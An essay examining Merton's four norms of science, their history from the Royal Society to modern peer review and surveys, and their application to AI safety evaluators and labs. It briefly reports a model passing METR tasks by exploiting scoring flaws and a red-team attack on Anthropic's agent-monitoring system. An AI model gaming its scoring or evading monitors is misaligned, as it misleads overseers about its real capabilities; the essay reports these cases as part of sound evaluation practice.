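# The professional norms of science as a model for AI researchers

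## What are the professional norms of science, and whom would they bind in AI?

The professional norms of science are shared rules of conduct that scientists teach to newcomers and enforce through approval or punishment. The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the best-known account in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), where he named four norms. Scientists share their findings (communalism), judge claims by impersonal criteria regardless of who makes them (universalism), answer to fellow experts for the truth of their claims whatever their private motives (disinterestedness), and test every claim before accepting it (organised scepticism).

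AI researchers still appeal to these norms. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Elon Musk on X that research must be correct and reproducible to count as science, and that this requires a detailed, peer-reviewed publication. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, read the post as a restatement of Merton's four norms. LeCun wrote it as a company employee, and companies now build most of the leading models. It is unclear how far a code that developed largely among academics could govern researchers at companies. The question matters most in AI safety research, which studies whether AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it.

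### Why Merton wrote the essay

German universities led the world in several sciences until the Nazi party took direct control of them. The party purged scientists for their ancestry or politics, and Albert Einstein, James Franck and Erwin Schrödinger were among those who left. *Merton Redux*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that the regime also moved money towards work that promised it a direct practical benefit. *The "Normative Structure" of Social Science* (Hillmert, 2021) traces Merton's first ideas about the norms of science to a 1937 lecture and to his dissertation on early experimental science in England.

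"Crisis invites self-appraisal", Merton wrote. Leslie (2021), in *The Arc of the Data Scientific Universe*, describes two steps in this appraisal. Merton first set out what scientists expect of one another, and then asked what kind of society lets them meet those expectations. His provisional answer was only that a democratic order gives science the fullest room to develop. He pointed out that undemocratic rulers such as the Medici, Louis XIV and Peter the Great had also paid for science.

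Merton inferred the norms, which nobody had written down as a code, from scientists' habits, their writings about the scientific spirit, and their indignation when a colleague misbehaved. So his essay is mainly evidence of what scientists approve of and condemn. Sociologists who went into laboratories from the 1970s onwards found scientists who kept secrets and clung to their own ideas, and many concluded that Merton had described science wrongly. Issues in Science and Technology instead reads the essay as a prescription for protecting science from the state. Either way, a norm can survive frequent violations as long as people still object to them.

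### The four norms

Merton called communalism "communism", in quotation marks. He argued that every finding builds on other people's work, so it belongs to the community, and the finder keeps only the recognition. That is why scientists quarrel fiercely over priority, the credit for being first to make a finding public. The French naturalist Réaumur followed the norm in the eighteenth century when he published trade secrets of steelmaking and asked his critics whether the public had no right to them. The English chemist Henry Cavendish broke it by leaving important discoveries unpublished. Merton thought the case instructive because Cavendish gained nothing by his silence, yet Aldous Huxley still called such a man "selfish and anti-social".

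Universalism applies to scientists' careers as well as their claims. When the Royal Society of London hesitated to admit John Graunt, a tradesman who had pioneered population statistics, Charles II told the fellows to admit him and any more such tradesmen they could find. The physicist Johannes Stark violated this norm in the 1930s when he classed "Aryan" physics as good and everyone else's as bad. Merton noticed that people like Stark still felt obliged to argue that their targets did poor science, and so conceded that work ought to be judged by its quality.

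Organised scepticism means suspending judgement until the evidence is in and exempting no belief from scrutiny. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, recently followed this norm even though doing so lowered its headline result. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR's first figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and without those passes the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Publishing the first figure without checking how the model had passed the tasks would have broken the norm.

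Merton described disinterestedness as "a distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives", not as unselfishness in individual scientists. He saw no satisfactory evidence that scientists have better characters than other people. He believed that fraud was almost absent from the history of science, though it may never have been that rare, and he thought this was because scientists know that other experts can check their results. A party spokesman who passes off racial doctrine as biology breaks the norm. A chemist can follow it even if she wants a prize above everything and reports her yields honestly because rivals will repeat the reaction.

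That spokesman can succeed because the audience cannot check the claims. Merton contrasted scientists with doctors and lawyers, who have more chances to exploit ignorance because their clients are laypeople. He expected the temptation to cheat to grow if scientists started addressing laypeople rather than one another. An AI company that describes a model's safety to customers, investors and legislators is in that position unless qualified outsiders can examine the same evidence.

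### Norms, codes, incentives and laws

A norm can exist without being written down. Colleagues enforce it by giving or withholding esteem, and people who have absorbed it feel bad when they break it. A written code lets newcomers learn the expectations and critics cite them. The US National Academies have published *On Being a Scientist*, a guide for young scientists, since 1989. Issues in Science and Technology's *On Being a Scientist in a Disrupted Research Landscape* (2026) describes the new edition they released in 2026. AI testing has written codes too. Nine countries and the European Union back the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which takes outside evaluators step by step through automated tests of what a model can do.

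An incentive rewards some conduct, whether or not anyone thinks it right. Scientists earn esteem only for work that reaches their colleagues, so esteem encourages them to publish, but money may not. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*, describe technology companies spending lavishly on a few top researchers, and a company can pay such a salary whether or not the work is ever published.

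The state enforces a law even on people who reject its purpose, and a law can permit what a norm condemns. Merton quoted an 1897 American court ruling that an inventor's discovery is "his absolute property" and that he may keep it from the public. Such a rule would have protected Cavendish, who withheld many of his discoveries. Private contracts can also conflict with the norms. A non-disparagement agreement bars an employee or former employee from criticising the company, even when organised scepticism calls for criticism.

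The same rule can take several of these forms. Reproducibility, for example, began as something scientists expected of each other. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now requires model evaluations to be reproducible, and requires evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure.

### Academics, lab staff and independent evaluators

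AI safety is a small field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in other work. A community of that size could enforce its norms largely through reputation, but its members work for very different employers.

Academics are the closest to the people Merton had in mind, since their careers still depend on publication. But Houssard cites a finding that about 70 per cent of new AI PhD graduates go straight into industry, so there are fewer academics in AI than one might expect. Safety research has become popular in university computer science departments, but none of them has enough chips to train a frontier model, which took more than 100,000 specialised chips in 2025, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

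Staff at the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have the chips and the models. They also write the system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Houssard compared papers and code from universities and companies and argues that the two groups follow different norms. Academics treat code mostly as a means of producing a paper, while in industry the code itself earns credibility and money. Their joint work leans towards industrial practice. Industry produced over 90 per cent of notable models in 2025, and it has become less open. United Nations University reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basics such as dataset size and training time for several of their largest systems.

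Labs may also leave safety findings unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that labs could have commercial reasons to withhold important safety work, though it grants that most unpublished work probably has a more mundane explanation, such as the time it takes to write a paper.

Independent evaluators test models that other people have built. Some work for governments, such as those at the UK's AI Security Institute, and others work for private organisations. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks the companies it evaluates to pay a market rate. Its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), forbids fees that depend on the outcome and excludes anyone with a financial interest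 in the company from the evaluation. Both organisations are trying to manage conflicts of interest, which are financial or personal stakes that could bias a researcher's judgement.

Some outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, work inside a lab with access to its models and staff. In early 2026 one such evaluator, a METR staff member, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and, according to METR, found several new vulnerabilities. Assessors often have to agree to secrecy in return for access. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codename.

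### Duties for someone who tests a model

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) is the fullest attempt to turn Merton's ideals into duties for safety researchers. Navaie argues that most AI research shows that a system can do something, which takes only one good demonstration. A safety researcher has to show that a system will not do something, even when a clever user pushes it, and no finite number of passed tests can prove that. Navaie therefore asks for more than ordinary science does, including at least one independent and hostile replication (a repeat of the study by people who want it to fail) for any major safety claim.

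Current practice looks far from this. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim. The sample is very small, one person did the coding, and a paper can hardly cite a replication done after it was published. Still, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives similar evidence. It lists research on alignment safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and reports that none of it had been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field moves so fast.

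Evaluators can follow the norm of universalism without giving every model an identical test, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look weaker than it is. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always score answers by the same criteria, but may vary the prompts if the aim is to find out the most that each model can do.

Communalism needs an exception, because a full account of how to get weapons advice out of a model is dangerous. UK AISI summarises a Canadian proposal for "selective disclosure", under which evaluators explain their aims and methods openly but withhold hazardous datasets and details of successful attacks. Apollo Research goes further. It starts every new project at the highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to open it up must justify doing so. This reverses Merton's norm, under which scientists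 had to justify secrecy. Navaie's version is closer to Merton's, since researchers must list what they withhold, give the reason, offer some route to access and say when the decision will be reviewed.

How much to report is partly a technical matter. OpenAI, whose own models are among those under test, recommends stating the claim, the setup, the budget and the checks for cheating. In one set of British tests of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 per cent, so a score reported without its budget is little guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

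| Norm | Duty of the tester | Written versions |
|---|---|---|
| Communalism | Publish the method, the budget and all results, including null ones; list whatever you withhold and why | Navaie; OpenAI |
| Universalism | Say beforehand what the test measures, and score every developer's model by the same criteria | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| Disinterestedness | Declare funding and other stakes; refuse pay that depends on the result | Navaie; Apollo Research |
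| Organised scepticism | Look for errors in your own scores, then have an independent team try to break the result | OpenAI; Navaie |

Knowing who paid for research helps readers who cannot check everything decide which claims to examine more closely. The duty to disclose funding therefore does not conflict with the duty to judge claims on their merits, though it can seem to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts an asterisk beside any reference that an AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. It still cites this work, and the asterisk is not a judgment of the claim.

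### Ideals, institutions and conditions

People who propose science as a model for AI may mean different things. Some mean its ideals, the four norms themselves. A company can adopt those quickly by posting them on its website.

Others want AI to adopt the institutions of science, such as peer review, tenure and credentials. In peer review, other specialists assess work before it is published or funded. Under tenure, a university can dismiss an academic only for stated causes and after due process. Credentials such as the doctorate help people get work but are not legally required. They differ from the licence that doctors, unlike physicists, need, which is a legal permission to practise that the issuing authority can revoke for misconduct. Institutions are harder to copy than ideals, but a determined funder or government could set up most of them for AI.

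The conditions those institutions depend on are harder to reproduce in AI. Merton's account of disinterestedness requires that results are public, that competent peers can test them, and that a scientist's standing depends on what those peers conclude. If a journal began to review safety evaluations, its referees could spot a bad argument, but they would have to take the scores on trust unless they could run the model. Outsiders sometimes get that access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in a pilot exercise. That access depended on the companies taking part, whereas a chemist who doubts a published reaction can buy the reagents and try it without the author's involvement.

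## How did science acquire these norms, and which conditions kept them in place?

Science acquired its norms slowly, and several of the institutions now credited with them arrived late. When Merton described the norms in 1942, many leading journals had no regular refereeing system, American professors and colleges had agreed on a standard for tenure only two years earlier, and the US government had no rules on research fraud. An institution that came after a norm cannot have produced it, though it may have helped maintain it.

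### Gentlemen and witnesses in the 1660s

The Royal Society of London began in 1660 and took the motto *Nullius in verba*, usually translated as "take no man's word for it". The fellows could not live up to it. Robert Boyle's air-pump, which Robert Hooke largely built for him in 1658 and 1659, was expensive, leaky and exhausting to work, so Boyle needed people to believe results they had not seen and could not easily repeat.

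Shapin and Schaffer (1985), in *Seeing and Believing*, describe how Boyle tried to get his experimental results accepted. He performed important experiments in front of witnesses and named the most distinguished of them in print. Hooke's rules for the Royal Society required witnesses to sign the register of experiments. Boyle compared the use of witnesses to a murder trial, in which two witnesses could convict a man but one could not. He also wrote at great length, with engravings of the actual air pump, so that readers could either copy an experiment or picture it well enough to accept it. He reported leaks and failures too, partly because admitting them would make readers more likely to believe him. Few readers ever copied the experiments. More than eight years after the first ones, Boyle admitted that there had been few successful replications, and by the mid-1670s he doubted that there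 would be many more.

These habits look much like communalism and organised scepticism. Disinterestedness took a less familiar form. According to Shapin, in *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England*, the fellows trusted gentlemen because a gentleman had his own income, so nobody could accuse him of saying what he was paid to say. Merchants, by contrast, might chase a quick profit or keep trade secrets. Boyle's technicians worked his pump, and one of them, Denis Papin, wrote up experiments and supplied some of the inferences. But a technician's word did not count as testimony, because Boyle paid for his work.

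The fellows adopted this code themselves from the manners of a gentleman's house, where calling a man a liar could lead to a duel. In 1667 Henry Oldenburg, the Society's secretary, privately warned a fellow who had denied an experiment that foreign investigators had reported. Such talk, he said, would destroy "all philosophical commerce". Good manners made disagreement bearable, but they also limited how sceptical anyone could be in public.

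Historians disagree about how far rank explains the trust. Keith Thomas, reviewing Shapin's later book *A Social History of Truth* in the London Review of Books in 1994, thought Shapin had gone beyond the evidence. Boyle did reject the word of "vulgar" divers who said they felt no extra weight under water, but his reasons were plausible regardless of the divers' rank, and he was right. Courtiers ranked far above divers but were notorious for flattery.

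Witnessing also fell short of what was claimed for it. Boyle never named more than three witnesses to an experiment, and the Society's weekly meetings averaged no more than about forty people. Universalism was the weakest of the norms. Wintroub (2019), in *The pharmakon of ‘If’*, argues that this scientific culture owed much of its character to the people it excluded because of their faith, gender or class. When Antoni van Leeuwenhoek, a Delft draper, reported tiny animals swimming in pond water, he got eight respected local people to vouch for him, most of them clergymen and lawyers with no technical knowledge of the subject.

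### The journal of 1665 and the claim to be first

An investigator who disclosed a discovery risked losing credit for it, so some hid their findings in code until they were ready to reveal them. Galileo circulated an anagram about Saturn in 1610, and Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram in 1676. A dated public record removes the need for this, because it lets people disclose a finding and keep the credit.

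Oldenburg started the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1665, and later writers have often credited him with planning this kind of record and with having experts vet it. Moxham and Fyfe (2017), in *The Royal Society and the Prehistory of Peer Review, 1665-1965*, reject much of that story. The 1664 letters that supposedly set out his plans for the journal were about the Society's own manuscript records. The journal was his private venture, and he had to work hard to find enough material to fill it. Baldwin (2020), in *Peer Review*, traces the belief that he invented refereeing to a 1971 paper by Harriet Zuckerman and Merton, the sociologist who named the norms. They had misunderstood or misdated some of Oldenburg's correspondence.

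Journals took a long time to become the place where scientists claimed priority. Isaac Newton kept his calculus out of print for decades and then fought Leibniz over who had found it first. Around 1800, Baldwin notes, a naturalist could still establish a claim through a lecture, a pamphlet or a newspaper article, but by 1900 the claim had to appear in a reputable journal. No authority ordered this change. Because scientists now had to publish their findings to claim priority, communalism no longer relied on good character alone.

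### Why the Royal Society took on referees

Refereeing grew out of the Royal Society's efforts to protect its reputation. In 1751 John Hill, a botanist who had failed to become a fellow, published a mocking review of weak papers from the *Transactions*. One was a 1703 account of how hunters in Ceylon caught waterfowl by wading up to their necks with clay pots over their heads. The Society's council responded in 1752 by taking over the journal and deciding on papers by secret ballot. It also began printing a notice, kept until 1957, that the Society was not responsible for the facts or reasoning in any paper.

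By 1830 two fellows, the mathematician Charles Babbage and the physician Augustus Granville, had attacked the committee's methods in print. Granville argued that science had become too specialised for a committee of at most twenty-one men to judge everything. In 1831 William Whewell, the Cambridge polymath who coined the word "scientist", proposed that two fellows should write and sign a joint report on each paper and that the Society should publish it. Whewell and the astronomer John Lubbock tried it first, but they disagreed vehemently about the paper and had trouble drafting a report that both would sign. The Society soon gave up joint verdicts and stopped publishing reports, but it kept the written report and made it confidential. Anonymous refereeing thus grew partly out of a failed attempt at open criticism.

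The referees' main job was to choose which papers deserved long and expensive publication in the *Transactions*, rather than to establish whether they were true. Moxham and Fyfe found that the Society's committees and referees considered the reliability of research only intermittently. In the 1850s they chose about 30 per cent of papers for this treatment, and from 1907 the Society told referees what each paper would cost to print. Referees could also do harm, as in 1845, when they rejected a paper by John Waterston that anticipated James Clerk Maxwell's work on the theory of gases. It lay in the archive until Lord Rayleigh arranged for its publication in 1892.

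Much good science was published without referees. When the French Academy of Sciences launched its weekly *Comptes rendus* in 1835, it decided not to ask for referees' reports because they would slow publication. Thirty years later, according to Fyfe et al., journals that put speed first still rarely used referees. Baldwin regards the choice as a matter of logistics, since nobody at the time thought less of a journal that relied on its editor. The Royal Society (2020) views its own history more favorably and credits peer review, despite its flaws, with making the wider editorial system more trustworthy. That seems fair, because a committee that takes outside advice is harder for one person's friends to control, even if it catches no more mistakes than a good editor would.

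### Doctorates and salaries

The gentleman's code could not last once science needed more people than the leisured classes could supply. German universities developed a replacement in the early nineteenth century. They paid professors to do research as well as teach, and came to expect doctoral students to write dissertations that added something new. The degree spread slowly. Yale awarded the first American PhDs in 1861, Johns Hopkins opened as a research university in 1876, and Oxford introduced its version only in 1917. Universities and the governments that funded them adopted the system to train researchers and certify their competence.

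The research university probably did more to strengthen these norms than its founders intended. A student who spends years working beside a scientist learns what colleagues will and will not forgive. Salaried careers also gave scientists a financial reason to seek their colleagues' esteem, because universities considered publications when they chose professors.

In the 1660s, Boyle's technicians lacked credibility because they worked for pay. By the twentieth century, most of the people whom scientists trusted drew a salary for their research, and their credibility came from their training and from colleagues who could check them. Thomas describes Shapin's view of this change as a move from trusting persons to trusting systems and institutions. Shapin adds that personal trust survives inside each speciality, in groups of perhaps a dozen or twenty people who know one another.

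This new profession did not need peer review to become established. According to Moxham and Fyfe, science in Britain was a profession at least fifty or sixty years before peer review began to seem indispensable. In 1922, one of the first British trade unions for scientists attacked the Royal Society's referees as "anonymous and irresponsible".

### Tenure, from 1915 to 1940

Employers could sack salaried scientists. In 1900 Stanford University forced out the economist Edward Ross after Jane Stanford, its co-founder, objected to his political views. After more such disputes, professors including John Dewey and Arthur Lovejoy founded the American Association of University Professors in 1915. In its declaration that year, the association compared professors to federal judges, whom a president appoints but cannot instruct. It called for secure posts and for a hearing by fellow academics before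 any dismissal.

A declaration by professors did not bind any university, and the Association took another 25 years to reach a joint statement with the Association of American Colleges, which represented the employers. Their 1940 statement limited probation to seven years, after which a college could dismiss a teacher only for adequate cause or in a genuine financial emergency. Universities adopted these terms one by one, in their own rules and contracts.

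The professors of 1915 wanted to protect unpopular opinions, many of them about economics and politics. They took scholarly standards for granted and claimed freedom only for conclusions that a scholar had reached through competent, patient and sincere inquiry. By their account, tenure protected people who already followed the norms.

### How peer review became indispensable

In 1936 Albert Einstein withdrew a paper from *Physical Review* because the editor had shown it to an anonymous referee. *In referees we trust?* (Baldwin, 2017) explains that his surprise was reasonable, because the journal had printed his famous paper on quantum mechanics with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen without consulting a referee, and it did not require refereeing for every paper until the 1960s. The referee was right that the withdrawn paper, which argued that gravitational waves do not exist, contained a mistake.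 After the referee raised the mistake informally with Einstein's assistant, Einstein published a corrected version elsewhere.

Editors turned to referees after the Second World War partly because they could not cope with the number of papers, but Baldwin attributes refereeing's status as the mark of proper science to public funding. By 1953 the US government was spending 25 times as much on science as before the war, and in the economic crisis of the 1970s politicians began to ask what the country was getting for the money. Senator William Proxmire ridiculed a federal grant for studying why humans, rats and monkeys clench their jaws under stress. Congressman John Conlan accused the National Science Foundation, which had awarded the grant, of ignoring its own referees, and demanded the referees' names and full reports.

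Congress held six days of hearings in July 1975, where many witnesses testified that review by colleagues was a crucial part of science. *In Referees We Trust?* (Baldwin, 2026) describes the scientists' case as a claim that awarding grants without expert review would violate a core principle of science. Most of the people defending this principle were born well before scientists adopted it. The Foundation agreed to show applicants the referees' full reports and set up an office to check that staff gave the reports proper weight, but it kept the referees' names secret. This compromise worked for both sides because legislators got some accountability and experts kept control of funding decisions.

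*Peer review* (2016), from Harvard's Department of the History of Science, summarises the historian Alex Csiszar's view that the pivotal moments for refereeing came when the public status of science was being renegotiated. The American standard then spread abroad. *Nature* made refereeing routine in 1973. *The Lancet* still boasted in 1989 that its reviewers were "advisers not decision makers", but it later adopted the American standard for fear of losing American authors and readers. In 2011 a British parliamentary committee called peer review crucial to the reputation of science, but also reported that there was "little solid evidence on its efficacy".

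### Rules against misconduct

Merton's optimism about fraud came to look misplaced, and the pressure for formal rules against it came largely from outside science. In 1981, after a run of fabricated results at leading American medical laboratories, a House subcommittee under Al Gore held hearings. Philip Handler, president of the National Academy of Sciences, told it that people were exaggerating the problem and that science corrected itself. Congress was not persuaded, and in 1985 it required institutions that received federal health-research money to have a procedure for investigating fraud. In 1989 the government created an office to oversee those investigations, and in 2000 it settled on a common definition of misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

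Such rules catch only the worst breaches. Journals and funders have since added requirements that cover more of researchers' ordinary work. Jamieson and McNutt, in *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science*, describe how major journals began requiring authors to disclose conflicts of interest, deposit their data and code, and register their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. The US National Institutes of Health require grantees to have training in responsible conduct. Journals and funders can enforce these requirements only because they have something researchers want, so a researcher at an AI company who needs neither a grant nor a journal article can ignore them.

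### Did slow publication and tenure produce the norms?

Communalism, organised scepticism and a gentlemanly version of disinterestedness were recognisable in Boyle's circle 250 years before the professors' declaration. The common explanation of scientific conduct, that slow journals make scientists careful and tenure makes them candid, therefore can't explain where the norms came from.

Universalism is the partial exception, because much of the progress towards it came late. The American National Research Council formalised its refereeing in the 1920s and 1930s partly to be fair to researchers without national reputations. Some journals began hiding authors' names from referees in the mid-1950s, and in 1969 the Royal Society explicitly provided for referees from outside its fellowship. Even this progress came more visibly from reforms to refereeing than from tenure.

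A better argument for tenure is that it gave American academics, few of whom had private fortunes, some of the independence that earlier scientists had. Boyle was rich, so an unwelcome result did not threaten his livelihood, and German professors held posts for life as civil servants well before 1915. On this view, the old condition is freedom from anyone who stands to gain from a particular answer, and tenure is one way to provide it.

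Recent changes at US science agencies suggest that such protection still matters. An article in Issues in Science and Technology argues that the National Institutes of Health and NASA had built Merton's norms into their expert reviews and conflict-of-interest rules. Since 2025 the administration has cancelled peer-reviewed grants that include terms related to race, gender or sexual orientation, and rule changes have removed tenure and whistleblower protections from agency staff. One suspended official described a "culture of fear". Agency staff still believe in the norms, but acting on them is now riskier.

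Britain's experience, however, suggests that the norms can survive without tenure. Parliament ended traditional tenure for new academic appointments in 1988, and British scientists have continued to publish, referee papers and dispute who made discoveries first. This is not a clean test, because the same law added a protection for academic freedom to university rules, and British employees have other safeguards against dismissal.

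The case for slow publication is weaker. The *Comptes rendus* came out weekly and was designed to publish quickly. In 1953, *Nature* published James Watson and Francis Crick's structure of DNA about three weeks after receiving it, without sending it to referees. Other scientists tested the claim after publication, as they had done with claims for most of the history of science.

### Physics after the preprint

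Particle physicists had mailed one another preprints, papers that no journal had yet accepted, for decades before Paul Ginsparg set up an electronic server for them at Los Alamos in 1991. The server became arXiv, where physicists now look for the latest work in their field. When it opened, *Physical Review* had been refereeing every paper for only about thirty years.

The best-known cases suggest that the norms survived. In September 2011 the OPERA team in Italy posted a preprint reporting that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light, and asked other physicists to find the mistake. The team itself traced the main fault to a loose fibre-optic cable, physicists at a neighbouring experiment timed the neutrinos at the speed of light, and by June 2012 OPERA had corrected its result. In July 2023 a South Korean group posted preprints claiming a superconductor that worked at room temperature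 and ordinary pressure. Laboratories in several countries tried the recipe and within about a month had traced much of the odd behaviour to an impurity. By comparison, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed claim of a room-temperature superconductor in October 2020 and did not retract it until September 2022.

Famous claims attract attention, but a dull preprint with an error in it may never get a critical reader. Physicists also still use older forms of screening. They send most of their work to journals, and Baldwin notes that readers may find a preprint somewhat questionable if it never reached a journal. Newcomers to arXiv may need an endorsement from an established author, much as outsiders once needed a fellow to present their papers to the Royal Society.

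More importantly, other scientists could still check results published as preprints. Anyone with a furnace and the right chemicals could try the Korean recipe. When an experiment is too large for outsiders to repeat, physicists have sometimes arranged for an independent check within the project. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has two separate teams with their own detectors, ATLAS and CMS, and both had to see the Higgs boson before the laboratory announced it in 2012. So speed alone would not stop AI companies from keeping the norms.

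### Which conditions mattered

In the table below, a "cause" is a condition that was present in some form while the norms were taking shape and gave people a reason to follow them. Calling a condition a cause is a judgement based on timing and mechanism, because the history can't be tested by experiment. A "later support" arrived after the norms and helped enforce or spread them. Science could have kept the norms without an "incidental" condition.

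| Condition | Role | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Competent peers can examine the work and try to repeat it | Cause | Boyle wrote for such readers, and physicists kept them when they moved to preprints |
| A researcher's standing depends on those peers | Cause | This held for gentlemen guarding their honour and later for salaried professors |
| Credit goes to whoever discloses a finding first | Cause | It made openness pay, though journals took until about 1900 to become the accepted route |
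| Researchers do not depend on someone who gains from a particular result | Cause | Private incomes provided this first, and secure academic posts later |
| Specialists know one another and expect to deal with one another again | Cause | It restrained the early fellows, and Shapin thinks it still sustains trust within specialities |
| Research doctorates and paid careers | Later support | They taught the norms to people outside the leisured class |
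| Refereeing before publication | Later support | It helped universalism, but became indispensable only from the 1970s |
| Tenure | Later support | The statements of 1915 and 1940 protected standards that scholars already held |
| Public funding that experts allocate | Later support | It kept politicians at a distance after 1945 |
| Misconduct and disclosure rules | Later support | Governments, funders and journals added them from the 1980s onwards |
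| High social rank | Incidental | Science dropped it and found other grounds for trust |
| Slow publication | Incidental | Fast journals and preprints worked under the same norms |

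## Do scientists follow the norms, and what makes it worth their while?

Scientists overwhelmingly endorse Merton's norms and mostly say they follow them, but few believe their colleagues do. Attempts to repeat published studies give some support to this doubt, because many authors had shared too little for anyone to check their work. Academics still publish most of what they are proud of. Economists and philosophers explain this largely by self-interest, since a scientist earns credit for a finding only by disclosing it.

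### The moon scientists and their counter-norms

In 1969 Ian Mitroff began studying whether scientists give up their theories when the evidence turns against them. The Apollo landings were close to an ideal test because many scientists had already committed themselves to a theory of where the moon came from, and each mission brought back new rocks. *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (Mitroff, 1974) reports on forty-two of the most prestigious, each of whom he interviewed four times between missions over three and a half years. The catalogue of his papers, the American Institute of Physics' *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists, 1969-1972* (2008), lists 271 interviews and includes the Nobel prize-winning chemist Harold Urey among the subjects.

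Mitroff asked the scientists which colleagues were most likely to cling to their theories whatever the rocks showed, and three names came up repeatedly. He then had the scientists rate these three, two other colleagues and themselves on ten scales, such as biased to impartial and rigid to flexible. In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Mitroff reports that they rated the three as biased, rigid and aggressive, but also as brilliant and creative, and often named them as the outstanding people in the programme. Their colleagues judged that the three had hardly changed their positions in three years of new evidence.

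Almost everyone he interviewed laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer. One called the disinterested scientist a myth, and added that such a person "probably wouldn't be worth much as a scientist". The same man admitted to making stronger statements in public than he believed, because nobody listens to neutral ones. The interviewees still considered cheating unacceptable. Another said a good scientist would change his theory if most of the evidence went against it, but would look for ways to defend it until then.

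Mitroff drew on these interviews to propose a counter-norm for each of Merton's norms, an opposite rule that scientists also follow and can defend. Schintler, McNeely and Witte (2023), in *A Critical Examination of the Ethics of AI-Mediated Peer Review*, list the counter-norms as solitariness, particularism, interestedness and organised dogmatism. A scientist who follows them withholds findings, judges claims partly by who makes them, and defends her own theory while doubting other people's. Mitroff thought science needed both sets of rules, each restraining the other. Few people would spend years on a hard problem without some passion for their own answer.

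The interviews are good evidence that scientists are partisan, but weaker evidence against Merton, who had never claimed that individual scientists were unselfish. Mitroff himself concluded that science advances when one scientist's discoveries conflict with another's. Research on the moon's origin advanced in roughly this way. The rocks were hard to reconcile with any of the leading theories, and by the mid-1980s most specialists had moved to a new one, in which a large body struck the young Earth. The stubbornness of three famous men did little lasting harm, because NASA had sent samples to many laboratories and their rivals could study the same evidence.

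Lunar science may also have been more partisan than most fields. One of Mitroff's subjects pointed out that theorists dominated it, because nobody had been able to experiment on the moon until two years earlier.

### What scientists endorse, do and see others do

Mitroff could show that counter-norms existed but not how widely scientists followed them. The standard source on that question is *Normative dissonance in science* (Anderson, Martinson and De Vries, 2007), which reports a survey of 3,247 scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Some had recently won their first large grant, and others were earlier in their careers, on postdoctoral training grants. About half of those invited replied.

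The survey paired each norm with a counter-norm and asked about both, so a respondent could support both openness and secrecy. *What Is Ethical Research?* (Christensen, Freese and Miguel, 2019) reproduces the wording, which the table below paraphrases. Two further pairs contrasted self-government by scientists with control by administrators, and quality of research with quantity.

| Norm | Statement of the norm | Statement of the counter-norm |
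|---|---|---|
| Communalism | Researchers share findings openly with colleagues | Researchers protect their newest findings to secure publications, patents or applications |
| Universalism | Researchers judge work only on its merit | Researchers judge work by the reputation and record of the person or group |
| Disinterestedness | Researchers want knowledge, not personal gain | Researchers compete for funding and recognition |
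| Organised scepticism | Researchers consider all new evidence, even against their own work | Researchers spend their careers promoting their own main findings |

Respondents rated each statement three times, from 0 (very little or not at all) to 2 (to a great extent), for how far it should describe scientists, how far it described their own behaviour and how far it described others' typical behaviour. Anderson, Martinson and De Vries added up the scores for norms and for counter-norms, and treated a difference of one point or less between the totals as a tie.

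Christensen and colleagues report that roughly 90 per cent of respondents endorsed the norms more strongly than the counter-norms. Between 60 and 70 per cent said their own behaviour was closer to the norms. Only 5 to 10 per cent thought the same of other scientists, while 60 to 75 per cent thought others mostly followed the counter-norms.

The second and third answers cannot both be right about the whole population, because the respondents' colleagues belong to it too. Christensen and colleagues lean towards the less flattering answer, the one about peers. Economists who study bribery ask company owners what similar firms pay, since few people will admit to paying bribes themselves, and asking scientists about their peers may likewise reveal more about secrecy and self-interest. Christensen and colleagues also allow that a few notorious frauds may have given scientists an unfairly low opinion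 of their peers.

The wording of the questions probably also accounts for part of the gap. Competing for recognition counts as a breach of disinterestedness in the survey, but Merton thought this competition was how science worked. Keeping a result private until the paper is ready also counts as secrecy, even if the biologist then publishes everything. So the survey is better evidence of disillusionment among scientists than of how often they withhold or distort results.

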